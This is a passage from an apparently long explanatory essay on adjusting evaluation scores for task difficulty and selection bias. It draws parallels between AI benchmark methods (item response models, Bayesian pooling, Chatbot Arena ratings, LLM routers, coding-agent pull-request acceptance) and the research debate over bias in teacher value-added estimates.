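In the results that Ho and colleagues analysed, the fitted formula explained an average of 71% of the variance across benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of the remaining variance is noise. Some also comes from AI models that specialise, which is why *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four abilities instead of one.

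### How much would the score change with other questions?

The Epoch index starts from whole-benchmark scores, but an evaluator who has the models' answers to every question can estimate each question's difficulty and use those estimates to work out how far a result would generalise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) does this. Published as NIST AI 800-3, it is the full report behind the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy described earlier.

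Suppose an AI model always solves 70 of a benchmark's 100 questions and never solves the other 30. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 70%, and running the test again would give the same result. But 70% is only an estimate of its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points.

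Evaluators often calculate only one interval, from the spread of scores across questions. NIST explains that this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions in a fixed benchmark stay the same from one run to the next. Evaluators who use it for a fixed benchmark may therefore dismiss a real difference as noise. Using the narrower benchmark interval to make claims about other questions risks treating noise as a real difference.

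Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, regressions that treat question difficulties as draws from a distribution. In the simplest version, the log odds of a correct answer depend on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, as in the Rasch formula. The regression also estimates how widely difficulty varies, which an evaluator needs to know to predict performance on new questions from the same population.

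A test of the approach used 22 frontier AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). On GPQA-Diamond, the regression gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. Every AI model had answered the same questions, so the regression had no difference in case mix to remove. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulty, that need checking. Even when the regression fits well, its results apply only to questions like those in the benchmark.

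The regression can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models NIST examined averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, results varied more from question to question, but a model tended to get the same result each time it attempted a given question, while repeated attempts at the same logic problem were less consistent. An evaluator seeking a more precise estimate should therefore put relatively more effort into adding new questions for the table problems and repeating attempts for the logic problems.

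### Sharing information when results are scarce

Some evaluations are too expensive to run on many tasks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in some benchmarks. Their framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical Bayesian regressions to results with several levels: repeated attempts belong to an item, items to a subdomain such as one kind of programming, and subdomains to a domain such as coding.

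The regression estimates all levels together and uses results from related groups to estimate each one. This partial pooling works like the shrinkage of teachers' value-added estimates. Suppose an AI model averages 45% across many domains but solves three of four cybersecurity tasks. If true success rates vary between domains with a variance of 0.02, and chance adds about 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625, the reliability of the cybersecurity result is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0625) = 0.24. The pooled estimate therefore moves 24% of the way from 45% to 75%, which gives 52%. If the AI model had solved 30 of 40 tasks, the reliability would be 0.76 and the estimate 68%. HiBayES makes this kind of adjustment on the log-odds scale and estimates the variation between groups from the data.

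Luettgau and colleagues designed the framework to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. By their rule of thumb, the conventional alternative, a t-test comparing two averages, needs 20 to 30 results per group. The regression also accounts for unequal numbers of tasks, so a domain with 500 questions need not dominate one with 20. Like shrinkage, pooling understates the ability of an AI model that really is exceptional in a domain with few results. Evaluators also have to specify starting assumptions and check that the fit has converged.

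A Bayesian fit can give the probability that an AI model's true success rate exceeds a limit. If a developer sets the limit at 25%, estimates of 24.9% and 25.1% fall on opposite sides of it but provide almost the same evidence. With a small sample, both might imply about an even chance that the true rate is above the limit. The developer can use that probability to decide whether to run more tests.

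### Why difficulty cancels in paired votes

Evaluators can avoid estimating a prompt's difficulty if two AI models answer the same prompt and someone compares the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that works this way. A user enters any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better answer. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 AI models from 90,000 users.

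Chiang and colleagues turned these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(Model 1 beats Model 2) = logistic(rating 1 − rating 2)

The formula contains no term for difficulty. To see why, suppose that a voter's impression of an answer depends on the AI model's ability minus the prompt's difficulty, plus some luck. When the voter compares two answers, the same difficulty counts against both, and the subtraction removes it:

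(ability 1 − difficulty) − (ability 2 − difficulty) = ability 1 − ability 2

The same result follows from the Rasch formula when answers are simply right or wrong. Consider only the prompts that exactly one of the two AI models solves. The probability that Model 1 is the one that solves it is:

odds 1 / (odds 1 + odds 2) = e^ability 1 / (e^ability 1 + e^ability 2)

Both odds are divided by the same e^difficulty, so it cancels. If the abilities are 1 and 0, the stronger AI model wins 73% of these decisive cases whether the prompts are easy or hard. Difficulty still affects how many decisive cases there are. At difficulty 0, exactly one model succeeds on half the prompts. At difficulty 5, this happens on about 2.4% of them, and both models fail on nearly all the rest. Very hard prompts do not bias the comparison, but an evaluator needs many more of them for a precise result.

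Bradley–Terry ratings, like test scores, need links to be comparable. Two AI models that were never paired can still be compared through common opponents. Only differences between ratings matter, so Chiang and colleagues fixed one AI model's rating at zero. The website chose some pairings more often than others so that it needed fewer votes, and Chiang and colleagues therefore weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of its pairing. This is a form of direct standardisation in which every possible pair of AI models has equal weight in the target mix.

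Difficulty cancels out only when it affects both AI models equally. If one model is weaker at coding, a rise in the share of coding prompts will lower its rating. Votes also measure preference, which can depend on an answer's length and formatting as well as its correctness. When each prompt has only one answer, as in most usage logs, difficulty can't cancel out, so the evaluator has to estimate it another way.

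### Where difficulty estimates come from

The answers of other AI models are the most direct evidence of what AI models find hard. The Epoch index and NIST's regressions both use them. However, difficulty estimated this way includes anything that makes models fail, even a mistake in the test. If an item's answer key is wrong, the strongest models will tend to answer correctly and be marked wrong, so the item will look very hard.

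Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such items among 20,986 questions answered by 114 AI models. They left out near-duplicates, so that no two AI models had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. Their formula gives each item a lower limit, which allows for lucky guesses, and an upper limit, which an AI model of any ability can reach but not exceed:

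P(correct) = lower limit + (upper limit − lower limit) × logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

One study compared two fits for each item, one in which the strongest AI models eventually match the answer key and one in which they eventually give a different answer. It flagged the item when the second fit was better. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong keys according to a separate check that used several strong AI models. Because the check relied on AI models, it could miss errors that they share. An evaluator should still inspect the items with the most extreme difficulty before using them in an adjustment.

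Difficulty for AI models may differ from difficulty for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that used 65 AI models in place of students. Its difficulty estimates correlated at only 0.35 with the items' established values. The correlation was 0.866 for the programming exam discussed earlier, so the agreement depends heavily on the test. A low correlation is a serious problem for someone designing a school exam, but less of a problem for an evaluator comparing AI models, who needs to know which items are hard for the models.

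Human completion time can measure difficulty without relying on any AI model's answers. The evaluation organisation METR uses it to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues compared these horizons with their own capability estimates, which don't use human times. A straight line fitted between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variance. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%.

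This agreement supports both methods, but it is only indirect evidence about difficulty because it compares the overall results of AI models rather than the difficulty of individual tasks. Newer models also tend to do better on both measures, which would produce a strong relationship even if human time were a poor guide to the difficulty of some tasks. For example, a person may need hours to copy and sort a large set of records that software can process in seconds.

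Question writers can label difficulty before anyone takes the test, but their labels can be nearly useless for adjusting AI scores. In GPQA-Diamond, question writers labelled questions as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level. When NIST estimated the questions' difficulty from the answers of 22 AI models, the three groups had almost the same median. Subject mattered more, with chemistry questions harder than those in physics and biology. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Using these labels as strata would change scores little, because the groups are nearly equal in difficulty for AI models.

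AI models can also rate a prompt's difficulty by reading it, which is practical even for millions of prompts. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admissions test, already labelled easy, medium or hard. The best AI rater, GPT-4.1, reached an agreement of 0.578 with those labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A much smaller language model trained on labelled questions reached 0.625. All the AI raters had trouble rating hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

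Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found a similar bias in ten AI models that rated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam. The best models' ratings had moderate rank correlations with the questions' actual difficulty, but these models systematically underestimated it. They did worse on questions with images, which the researchers had converted to text. Both studies compared the ratings with difficulty for students, so neither shows how well AI raters would predict difficulty for other AI models.

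If a rater underestimated the difficulty of every prompt by the same amount, the comparison between models would not change. Mistaking hard prompts for easy ones, while rating the easy ones correctly, is much worse. Suppose a rater wrongly labels a random half of the hard prompts in the example of Models A and B as easy. A's success rate on prompts labelled easy falls from 90% to 86%, because they now include a few hard ones. B's rate falls from 95% to 72%, because it received many more hard prompts. Their rates on the prompts still labelled hard stay at 50% and 60%. With equal weight on each label, A now scores 68% and B 66%, although B is better on both easy and hard prompts.

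## Does sorting pupils to teachers bias value-added estimates?

Schools know a good deal about their pupils when they assign them to classes. Rothstein's *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* (2009) points out that a principal may group pupils of similar ability, send weak readers to a teacher who is good at teaching reading, separate children who cause trouble together, or reward a favoured teacher with an easy class. Parents also press for the teacher they want.

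Much of this knowledge overlaps with past test scores. Among North Carolina fifth graders, Rothstein found that a single reading score from the year before explained 63.5% of the variation in reading scores within schools. Adding five more past scores raised this to about 69%. Another 28 facts about each pupil, such as parents' education and hours of television, added only 0.3 percentage points. Sorting pupils on characteristics missing from the records can still bias the estimates.

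### An effect on the past

A placebo test looks for an effect where none can exist. For example, a fifth-grade teacher cannot have changed what pupils learned in fourth grade. If a regression shows such an effect, the teachers' pupils must have differed before fifth grade.

Rothstein (2008), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, ran this test on 60,740 North Carolina pupils in 3,040 fifth-grade classes. In the simplest version, which used gain scores, fifth-grade teachers' estimated effects on fifth-grade gains had a within-school standard deviation of 0.15 in maths and 0.11 in reading. Rothstein then estimated the same teachers' "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade gains. If pupils had been randomly assigned to teachers, the standard deviation of these effects should have been about zero after correction for chance. It was 0.08 in both subjects, about half the fifth-grade figure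 in maths and nearly three-quarters of it in reading.

These differences distort the estimates because gains tend to reverse. A pupil whose fourth-grade gain is one standard deviation above average typically has a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average. A teacher whose pupils made very large gains the year before will therefore look ineffective, and a teacher whose pupils had a bad year will get credit for their recovery.

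Controlling for prior scores did not remove the false effects. Fifth-grade teachers still clearly predicted fourth-grade gains in reading. In maths, the pattern was no longer statistically significant once Rothstein also controlled for pupils' fourth-grade teachers, although the estimated effects remained large.

Schools in North Carolina did not assign pupils to teachers at random, even among pupils with the same prior scores. How much this biases teachers' value-added estimates depends on whether the information that schools used still predicts scores after the controls, and a placebo test does not measure that.

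### Assigning classes at random

A more direct check is to estimate teachers' effects from ordinary records, assign classes to them at random the next year, and see whether the predicted differences appear. Forecast bias is the share of a predicted difference that fails to appear. Suppose two teachers' estimates differ by 0.10, but their randomly assigned classes finish only 0.085 apart on average. The slope of actual differences on predicted ones is then 0.85, and forecast bias is 15%:

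forecast bias = 1 − slope

Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, tested for this bias in 156 Los Angeles classrooms. For each pair of teachers in the same school and grade, they chose at random which of two classes each would teach. They compared the gap between the two classes' end-of-year scores with the gap predicted by the teachers' earlier value-added estimates. Estimates that controlled for pupils' prior scores gave unbiased predictions, and those that also controlled for class averages gave the most accurate ones. Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *Validating Measures of Effective Teaching Using Random Assignment*, repeated the test in several districts and also found no significant bias in the predictions.

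The experiments are reassuring but imprecise, because few schools let researchers assign classes at random. Their slopes have standard errors of about 0.2 or more, so even a slope of 1 would have a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.4. Before the second experiment, Rothstein had simulated how principals might sort pupils using information missing from the records, and found plausible slopes from about 0.6 to 1. The experiments did little to narrow that range. They also randomised only within schools, so they don't test comparisons between teachers in different schools.

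### When a teacher leaves

Chetty and colleagues got a much more precise answer without an experiment by using New York City records to study what happened when teachers left or joined a grade.

Suppose a grade has four classes of equal size, and a teacher with an estimate of 0 replaces one with an estimate of 0.20. The average estimate for the grade's teachers falls by 0.05. If the estimates are right, the new cohort's average score should be 0.05 lower than the previous cohort's. How the principal assigned pupils to classes doesn't affect the comparison, because it uses the average for the whole grade. As in their forecasts, Chetty and colleagues left the years under comparison out of each teacher's estimate.

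This design still assumes that changes in staff are unrelated to changes in the pupils who enter the grade. Chetty and colleagues thought this plausible because parents are unlikely to switch a child's school immediately when a single teacher arrives or leaves.

The slope was 0.974, which means a forecast bias of 2.6%. This is not significantly different from zero, but the 95% interval extends to 9.1%. In the same design, controlling for prior scores removed most of the bias from sorting. Forecast bias was 5%, still not significantly different from zero, when the regression controlled only for pupils' own prior scores, and it exceeded 40% when the regression left out prior scores.

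Chetty and colleagues matched pupils to their parents' tax records and found that leaving traits such as family income out of value-added models caused a forecast bias of at most 0.3%. Children from richer families had teachers with only very slightly higher estimates, and the difference vanished once the regression controlled for prior scores. About 85% of the variation in teachers' effects lay within schools, where parents may have little say over who teaches their child.

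### The reply from North Carolina

*Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles* (Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, 2014) applied the same design in a second city and found a slope of 1.03. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2017) applied it to North Carolina, where nearly half the schools are rural, and found the same slope, with a standard error of 0.021.

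But Rothstein ran a placebo test on the design. New fifth-grade teachers cannot change the scores their pupils earned in fourth grade, so a change in the teachers' average value-added estimate should not predict a change in those earlier scores. It did, with a slope of 0.144 and a standard error of 0.021. When a grade's teachers had higher estimates than the year before, its pupils also tended to arrive with higher scores. Differences between the pupils might therefore explain some of the improvement that Chetty and colleagues attributed to teachers.

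Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing teachers. If a teacher appears in the records for only one year, no other years are available to calculate an estimate, so Chetty and colleagues dropped such teachers and their pupils from the grade's averages. But the design avoids bias from sorting only if it covers the whole grade. If a school puts its strongest pupils with its best teacher, and that teacher has no estimate, leaving out the class lowers both the staff's average estimate and the pupils' average score. The two then move together even if staff changes are random.

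Rothstein kept the missing teachers in the sample, counting each one as average because shrinkage assigns the average to a teacher with no data, and also controlled for changes in prior scores. The control alone gave a slope of 0.933, and both corrections together gave 0.860. Rothstein settled on about 0.85, which is a forecast bias of about 15%.

### The original authors' defence

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) answered under the same title, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, and rejected both repairs. On missing teachers, they argued that the cleanest test is to look only at grades where nobody is missing. The slopes from the two sets of records were as follows, where 1 means no forecast bias:

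| Treatment of teachers without an estimate | New York City | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the teachers and their pupils | 0.974 | 1.097 |
| Keep them and count each teacher as average | 0.877 | 0.936 |
| Use only grades where every teacher has an estimate | 0.990 | 1.081 |

The North Carolina slope of 1.03 comes from a version that also allows for good and bad years in each school. In grades with no missing teachers, neither place shows any sign of forecast bias, and the Los Angeles slope is 0.973.

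Rothstein called these estimates imprecise because fewer than a third of the grades qualify. Their standard errors are about 0.045, which is larger than for the full sample but small enough to exclude a slope of 0.85 in New York. A better reason for caution is that schools where every teacher stays long enough to have an estimate may sort pupils differently from schools with high turnover. However, the New York schools without missing teachers resembled the rest of the district in their recorded traits.

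Chetty and colleagues also showed that counting missing teachers as average creates bias. Teachers in the same school and grade tend to resemble each other, with a correlation of about 0.2. Suppose a teacher at −0.10 leaves and the replacement has no estimate. The best guess for the replacement is 0.2 × −0.10 = −0.02, so the class should improve by 0.08. Counting the replacement as average predicts an improvement of 0.10, and the shortfall of 0.02 looks like forecast bias. In a simulation where 20% of teachers were missing and the true slope was 1, counting them as average gave a slope of about 0.93, an error that would explain about half of Rothstein's 15%.

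Chetty and colleagues objected that the same scores enter both sides of the placebo test. Suppose a school's pupils score unusually well in 1993 because the curriculum happens to match the test questions. That year's fourth graders enter fifth grade in 1994 with high prior scores. A fifth-grade teacher who was at the school in 1993 also gets a higher value-added estimate, because the estimate uses that year's results. If this teacher leaves after 1994, the staff's average estimate falls in 1995. Prior scores fall too, because the next cohort took its fourth-grade test in an ordinary year. Both fall together even though the two cohorts are equally able. Chetty and colleagues simulated such shocks with pupils assigned to teachers at random. The main slope was correctly close to 1, but the placebo slope was 0.138, almost the same as the 0.144 from North Carolina.

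They then removed the likely sources of this overlap from the New York records. Using only staff changes that did not involve teachers moving between grades in the same school reduced the placebo slope from 0.171 to 0.031, which is not significantly different from zero. If the original 0.171 had reflected real differences between pupils, the main slope should have fallen too. About 66% of a difference in prior scores between cohorts carries over to the next year, so the expected fall was 0.66 × (0.171 − 0.031) = 0.09, from 0.957 to about 0.86. The main slope was actually 0.968. This is the strongest evidence in the exchange that the correlation with prior scores did not inflate the original result. It also suggests that controlling for prior scores, as Rothstein did, removes part of the teachers' real effect.

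One of Rothstein's findings does not fit this explanation, because a lucky test year cannot alter pupils' demographic traits. He found that changes in the staff's average estimate also predicted changes in traits such as race and eligibility for free school lunches. The slope was small, at 0.035, but clearly different from zero. It fell to 0.001 when he included the missing teachers, as expected if their absence was the cause. Chetty and colleagues replied that they had found no such link in New York, where they used traits from parents' tax records. Rothstein considered this a weak test because school staff cannot see those traits and so are unlikely to sort pupils by them.

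### How far apart are the two sides?

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Each reproduced the other's main calculations, and the results from New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles are very similar. Both accept that estimates with good controls for prior scores mostly reflect what teachers do. Chetty and colleagues described the disagreement as whether teachers cause 95.7%, 93.3% or 86.0% of a predicted difference. On these figures, a school that expects to gain 0.10 by replacing one teacher with another would gain between 0.086 and 0.096. Chetty and colleagues considered this range too narrow to affect whether evaluating teachers this way can help pupils.

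Chetty and colleagues and Rothstein still disagree about how to treat teachers without estimates and whether prior scores can test the design. Results from grades where every teacher has an estimate favour Chetty and colleagues, while the demographic result supports some of Rothstein's doubts. A forecast bias of a few per cent fits most of the evidence, and 15% is probably too high. But the two sides also disagree about which kind of bias matters, and a small forecast bias is less reassuring if another kind matters more.

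### Right on average, wrong for one teacher

Forecast bias describes groups of teachers. A set of estimates can have none and still be wrong about every teacher in it, as in this invented example:

| Teacher | Estimate | True effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| R | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| S | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The average true effect is 0.10 for P and Q and −0.10 for R and S, as predicted. An experiment would therefore give a slope of 1, even though Q is three times as effective as P and has the same estimate.

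The errors cancel here because bias and true effect are negatively correlated. In general, leaving chance aside, the slope depends on three quantities:

slope = (V + C) / (V + B + 2C)

V is the variance of teachers' true effects, B is the variance of the bias, and C is the covariance between the two. If bias and true effect are uncorrelated, C is zero, and a slope of 0.85 gives B / V = 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. The square root of this ratio is about 0.42, so the standard deviation of the bias would be about 42% of the standard deviation of true effects. Chetty and colleagues put the standard deviation of true effects in maths at about 0.14, so a typical teacher's estimate would be off by roughly 0.06 because of the pupils in the class.

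Bias can be larger than the slope suggests if it is negatively correlated with teachers' true effects. Rothstein cites a 2015 study by Horváth that estimated this correlation at −0.3 for North Carolina teachers. At that correlation, a slope of 0.85 implies that the variance of the bias is 32% of the variance of true effects. Even with a slope of exactly 1, the ratio could be 9%. If the correlation could take any value, a slope of about 0.85 would be consistent with a ratio anywhere from 4% to 100%.

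Rothstein considered what this would mean for individual teachers in a district with so much data that chance played no part. With a slope of 0.85 and no correlation, more than a quarter of the teachers whose estimates fell in the bottom tenth would not belong there. With a correlation of −0.3, more than a third would not. With three years of ordinary noisy data and no correlation, nearly half would not. More years of data reduce chance errors, but not this bias if a school gives a teacher the same kind of pupils every year. Shrinkage does not remove the bias either.

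Chetty and colleagues designed their study to measure forecast bias, and they accept that bias for individual teachers could be even larger than Rothstein suggested. They object to calculating this individual bias from forecast bias and an assumed correlation, and want researchers to measure it directly. In their view, the right measure depends on the decision. With a forecast bias of 10%, the expected gain from using the estimates to choose teachers is 10% lower, regardless of which teachers are misjudged, but a teacher facing dismissal has more reason to care about the error in their own estimate.

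### What prior scores miss

The example of teachers P to S may be close to what happens in practice. In *Why Does Value-Added Work?*, Staiger, Kane and Johnson (2025), two of whom had worked on the Los Angeles studies, asked why estimates from such simple regressions keep passing tests of forecast bias. Using eleven years of North Carolina data, they concluded that ordinary value-added estimates are biased for individual teachers but unbiased as forecasts across a sample of teachers, because the bias offsets differences in true effectiveness.

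The main cause they identified is measurement error in the prior test. A pupil's score on one day is a noisy measure of what the pupil knows, and noise in a control variable makes its coefficient too small. Rothstein put the reliability of North Carolina's fourth- and fifth-grade reading tests at 0.86. If the coefficient on true prior knowledge is 0.80, a regression on the noisy score will estimate it at roughly 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.69. A class that starts 0.5 standard deviations above average should then finish 0.40 above average with an average teacher, but the regression predicts only about 0.34. The teacher gets 0.06 of undeserved credit, and the teacher of a class that starts 0.5 below average loses as much. In the earlier example, a noisy difficulty rating helped Model A in the same way, because mislabelled hard prompts left it ahead of the better Model B.

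Controlling for class averages should reduce this error, since much of the noise in individual scores cancels out over a whole class. This may be why such controls gave the best predictions in the Los Angeles experiment. Staiger and colleagues propose correcting the coefficient for measurement error instead. They found little evidence for another suspected source of bias, that some pupils steadily learn faster than others whatever their starting point.

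If the prior test measures pupils' knowledge poorly, their previous teachers may be better judges of it. Aucejo, Gok Karci and Ugalde Araya (2026) checked this in *The Role of Teacher Private Information in Predicting Student Test Scores*, using ratings from North Carolina. From 2007 to 2011, teachers there rated each pupil's mastery of the subject on a four-level scale on the day of the test, before they knew the result. Nearly 40% of the ratings differed from the level the pupil's score indicated. These differences were more common for Black pupils, pupils from poor families, English learners and pupils in special education.

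These gaps predicted how the pupils scored a year later, usually with a different teacher, which suggests they were not simply teachers' mistakes. In maths, they explained more of the variation than gender, race, poverty, special education and English-learner status combined. When Aucejo and colleagues added them to the regression, the coefficient on prior scores rose by about 13% in maths and 17% in reading, as expected if measurement error had made it too small.

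The gaps were also correlated with value-added estimates that ignored them, so some teachers had been getting credit or blame for what their pupils already knew. When the estimates took the gaps into account, only 67.4% of the teachers who had been in the bottom 5% under the ordinary regression stayed there in maths, and 63% in reading. Some of this movement is expected, because a small change in an estimate can move a teacher near any cut-off across it. The comparison also cannot show that the new bottom 5% is more accurate than the old one. To test that, researchers would need to assign classes at random again and see which set of estimates better predicts the results.

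## What bias remains when prompts are sorted to AI models?

Principals and parents know things about pupils that prior scores miss. Similarly, the people and software that choose an AI model often have information about a task that its difficulty label leaves out. The resulting bias depends on how much the prompts differ between AI models and how much of that difference the adjustment removes.

### How users choose

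Users send more demanding work to stronger AI models, but the tendency can be mild. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, the most capable class of Claude models they could select, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Opus's share also rose with the hourly wage of people who do a task for a living, though wages are only a rough guide to difficulty. For each extra $10 an hour, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points among customers who connect their own software to Claude.

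Sorting on this scale would change raw scores little. Suppose computing and educational tasks are equally common, and every AI model's success rate is 20 percentage points lower on computing tasks. Computing would then make up 55% of Opus's tasks and 45% of the other models' tasks, which would lower Opus's raw score by 0.10 × 20 = 2 points relative to theirs. In the earlier example of Models A and B, the shares of hard prompts differed by 60 percentage points, and the effect was 21 points.

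Users also differ in skill. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, with Claude judging success. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after Anthropic also controlled for the AI model, the type of use and the country. If experienced users prefer one AI model, their skill will raise its score, even if the evaluator measures every prompt's difficulty perfectly.

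People also decide whether to ask an AI model at all. On METR's fixed set of time-horizon tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours. In usage data that Anthropic (2026) published in January, mostly from the same model, the success rate was 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours for business software and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic suggests these times are longer because users break long jobs into steps and correct mistakes along the way, and because they bring tasks they expect to work. Adjusting for difficulty could worsen the bias from this choice of tasks. If users bring only the long tasks that suit Claude, those tasks will be labeled hard because they take people a long time, and Claude will get extra credit for solving them.

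Controlling for more features of the prompt may still leave differences that nobody can interpret. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) compared real conversations after controlling for users' intent, the topic and measured features of prompts and answers. The odds that a user repeated a prompt were still about four times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT. The paper warns against reading this as a difference in performance, because users chose their own chatbot and the two groups may differ in unmeasured ways.

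### What routers respond to

A router can change an AI model's case mix overnight. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5 router, the use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users but not for paying ones. The few free users who had selected a reasoning model by hand probably had unusually demanding prompts. If so, the model's raw score would have risen when the router added more ordinary prompts and fallen after the withdrawal, without any change in the model. OpenAI explained that the router also sent prompts to smaller "mini" models once a user reached a usage limit. Heavy users are therefore probably over-represented in those models' logs.

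Routers may not send the hardest prompts to the strongest AI models. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) gave 800 benchmark questions to six commercial routers in 14 settings. They measured the link between a question's difficulty and the chosen AI model's ability on a scale from −1 to 1, and it did not exceed 0.20 in any setting. So when two questions differed in difficulty and went to AI models of different ability, the harder question went to the stronger model at most 60% of the time. In two settings, harder questions went significantly more often to weaker models.

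Most routers followed the source of the question instead, sending nearly every question from one benchmark to the same AI model. In five settings, they also tended to send questions with short expected answers to the more expensive models, although questions with long answers were usually harder. In logs from such a router, the strongest AI model's raw score could overstate its ability, whereas the score would understate it if the router worked as intended.

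Routers that balance accuracy against cost have little reason to send the hardest prompts to the strongest model. Under the Rasch formula, the gain from using the stronger of two AI models is:

gain = logistic(stronger ability − difficulty) − logistic(weaker ability − difficulty)

If the strong AI model has an ability of 2 and the cheap one has an ability of 0, the gain from using the strong model is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1. The gain is only about 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both models usually fail, or at −3, where both usually succeed. A cost-conscious router would therefore send moderately hard prompts to the strong model and the easiest and hardest prompts to the cheap one.

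An evaluator can easily see sorting by topic and divide the results accordingly. But if one AI model receives nearly all the maths questions, the others have too few maths results to compare, which is the problem of common support again. The evidence comes from benchmark questions rather than live traffic. Wang and colleagues also work for a company, Fastino Labs, and propose their own router. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a related pattern in 12 other routers. On hard questions, these routers kept choosing AI models that were strong overall, although correct answers were spread more evenly across the available models.

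### Five coding agents and 7,156 pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which maintainers either merge or close without merging. Pinna and colleagues compared the acceptance rates of five coding agents' pull requests to projects on GitHub. They kept only pull requests that had been merged or closed and that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with certain open licences. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, used the same source data without these filters. The last column below combines Rahman and colleagues' rates for each task type, weighted by the number of pull requests.

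| Agent | Pull requests after filtering | Accepted | Accepted in the 11 weeks all agents shared | Accepted without the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 74.4% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 72.6% | 59% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 43% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 68.0% | 54% |

The agents worked on different mixes of tasks. New features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, and bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's. Swapping one for the other hardly affects a raw score, because maintainers accepted new features and bug fixes at almost the same rate (66.1% and 66.0%). They accepted 82.1% of documentation changes, but documentation's share of an agent's pull requests ranged only from 8.6% to 16.9%. Multiplying that 8.3-point difference by the 16-point gap in acceptance between documentation and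 new features gives a bias of about 1.3 percentage points.

Indirect standardisation confirms that task mix explains very little of the gap between these agents. This method applies the overall acceptance rate for each task type to each agent's mix, with a single rate of 71% for the smaller types. It predicts that all five agents would have about 68% to 70% of their pull requests accepted, but the actual rates differ by 16 points. Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor, which is true of whether a pull request succeeds but not of the differences between these agents.

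Comparing agents within task types showed where they differ. Maintainers accepted 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes, 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. For changes to tests, Devin was slightly ahead of Codex, by 64.7% to 59.6%. Claude Code had the highest rate for documentation, 92.3%, but that was only 12 of 13 pull requests.

Six of the 64 comparisons between two agents on one type of task were statistically significant, five on bug fixes and one on features. Pinna and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.0008 for each test, because 64 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about three false positives. Many of the groups were too small to reveal even a large difference, so the agents in the other 58 comparisons may still differ.

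The period each agent's data covered mattered more than the task mix. Codex's data covered 12 weeks, while Devin's covered 32, during which its acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80%. In the 11 weeks that all five agents shared, Devin's rate was 6.4 points higher than over its whole period, and Codex led it by 11.9 points instead of 16.3.

The filters mattered most. Codex led Copilot by about 10 points with them and 40 without them. Part of this difference may come from how the two papers counted. Rahman and colleagues divided merged pull requests by all submitted ones, so those still open lowered the rate. But the filters also kept 44% of Copilot's pull requests and only 9% of Codex's, because 98.2% of Codex's had received no review comments. A reviewer may comment because something looks wrong, so keeping only reviewed work can select very different parts of each agent's output, and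 it isn't clear which sample is right.

### Repositories, reviewers and users

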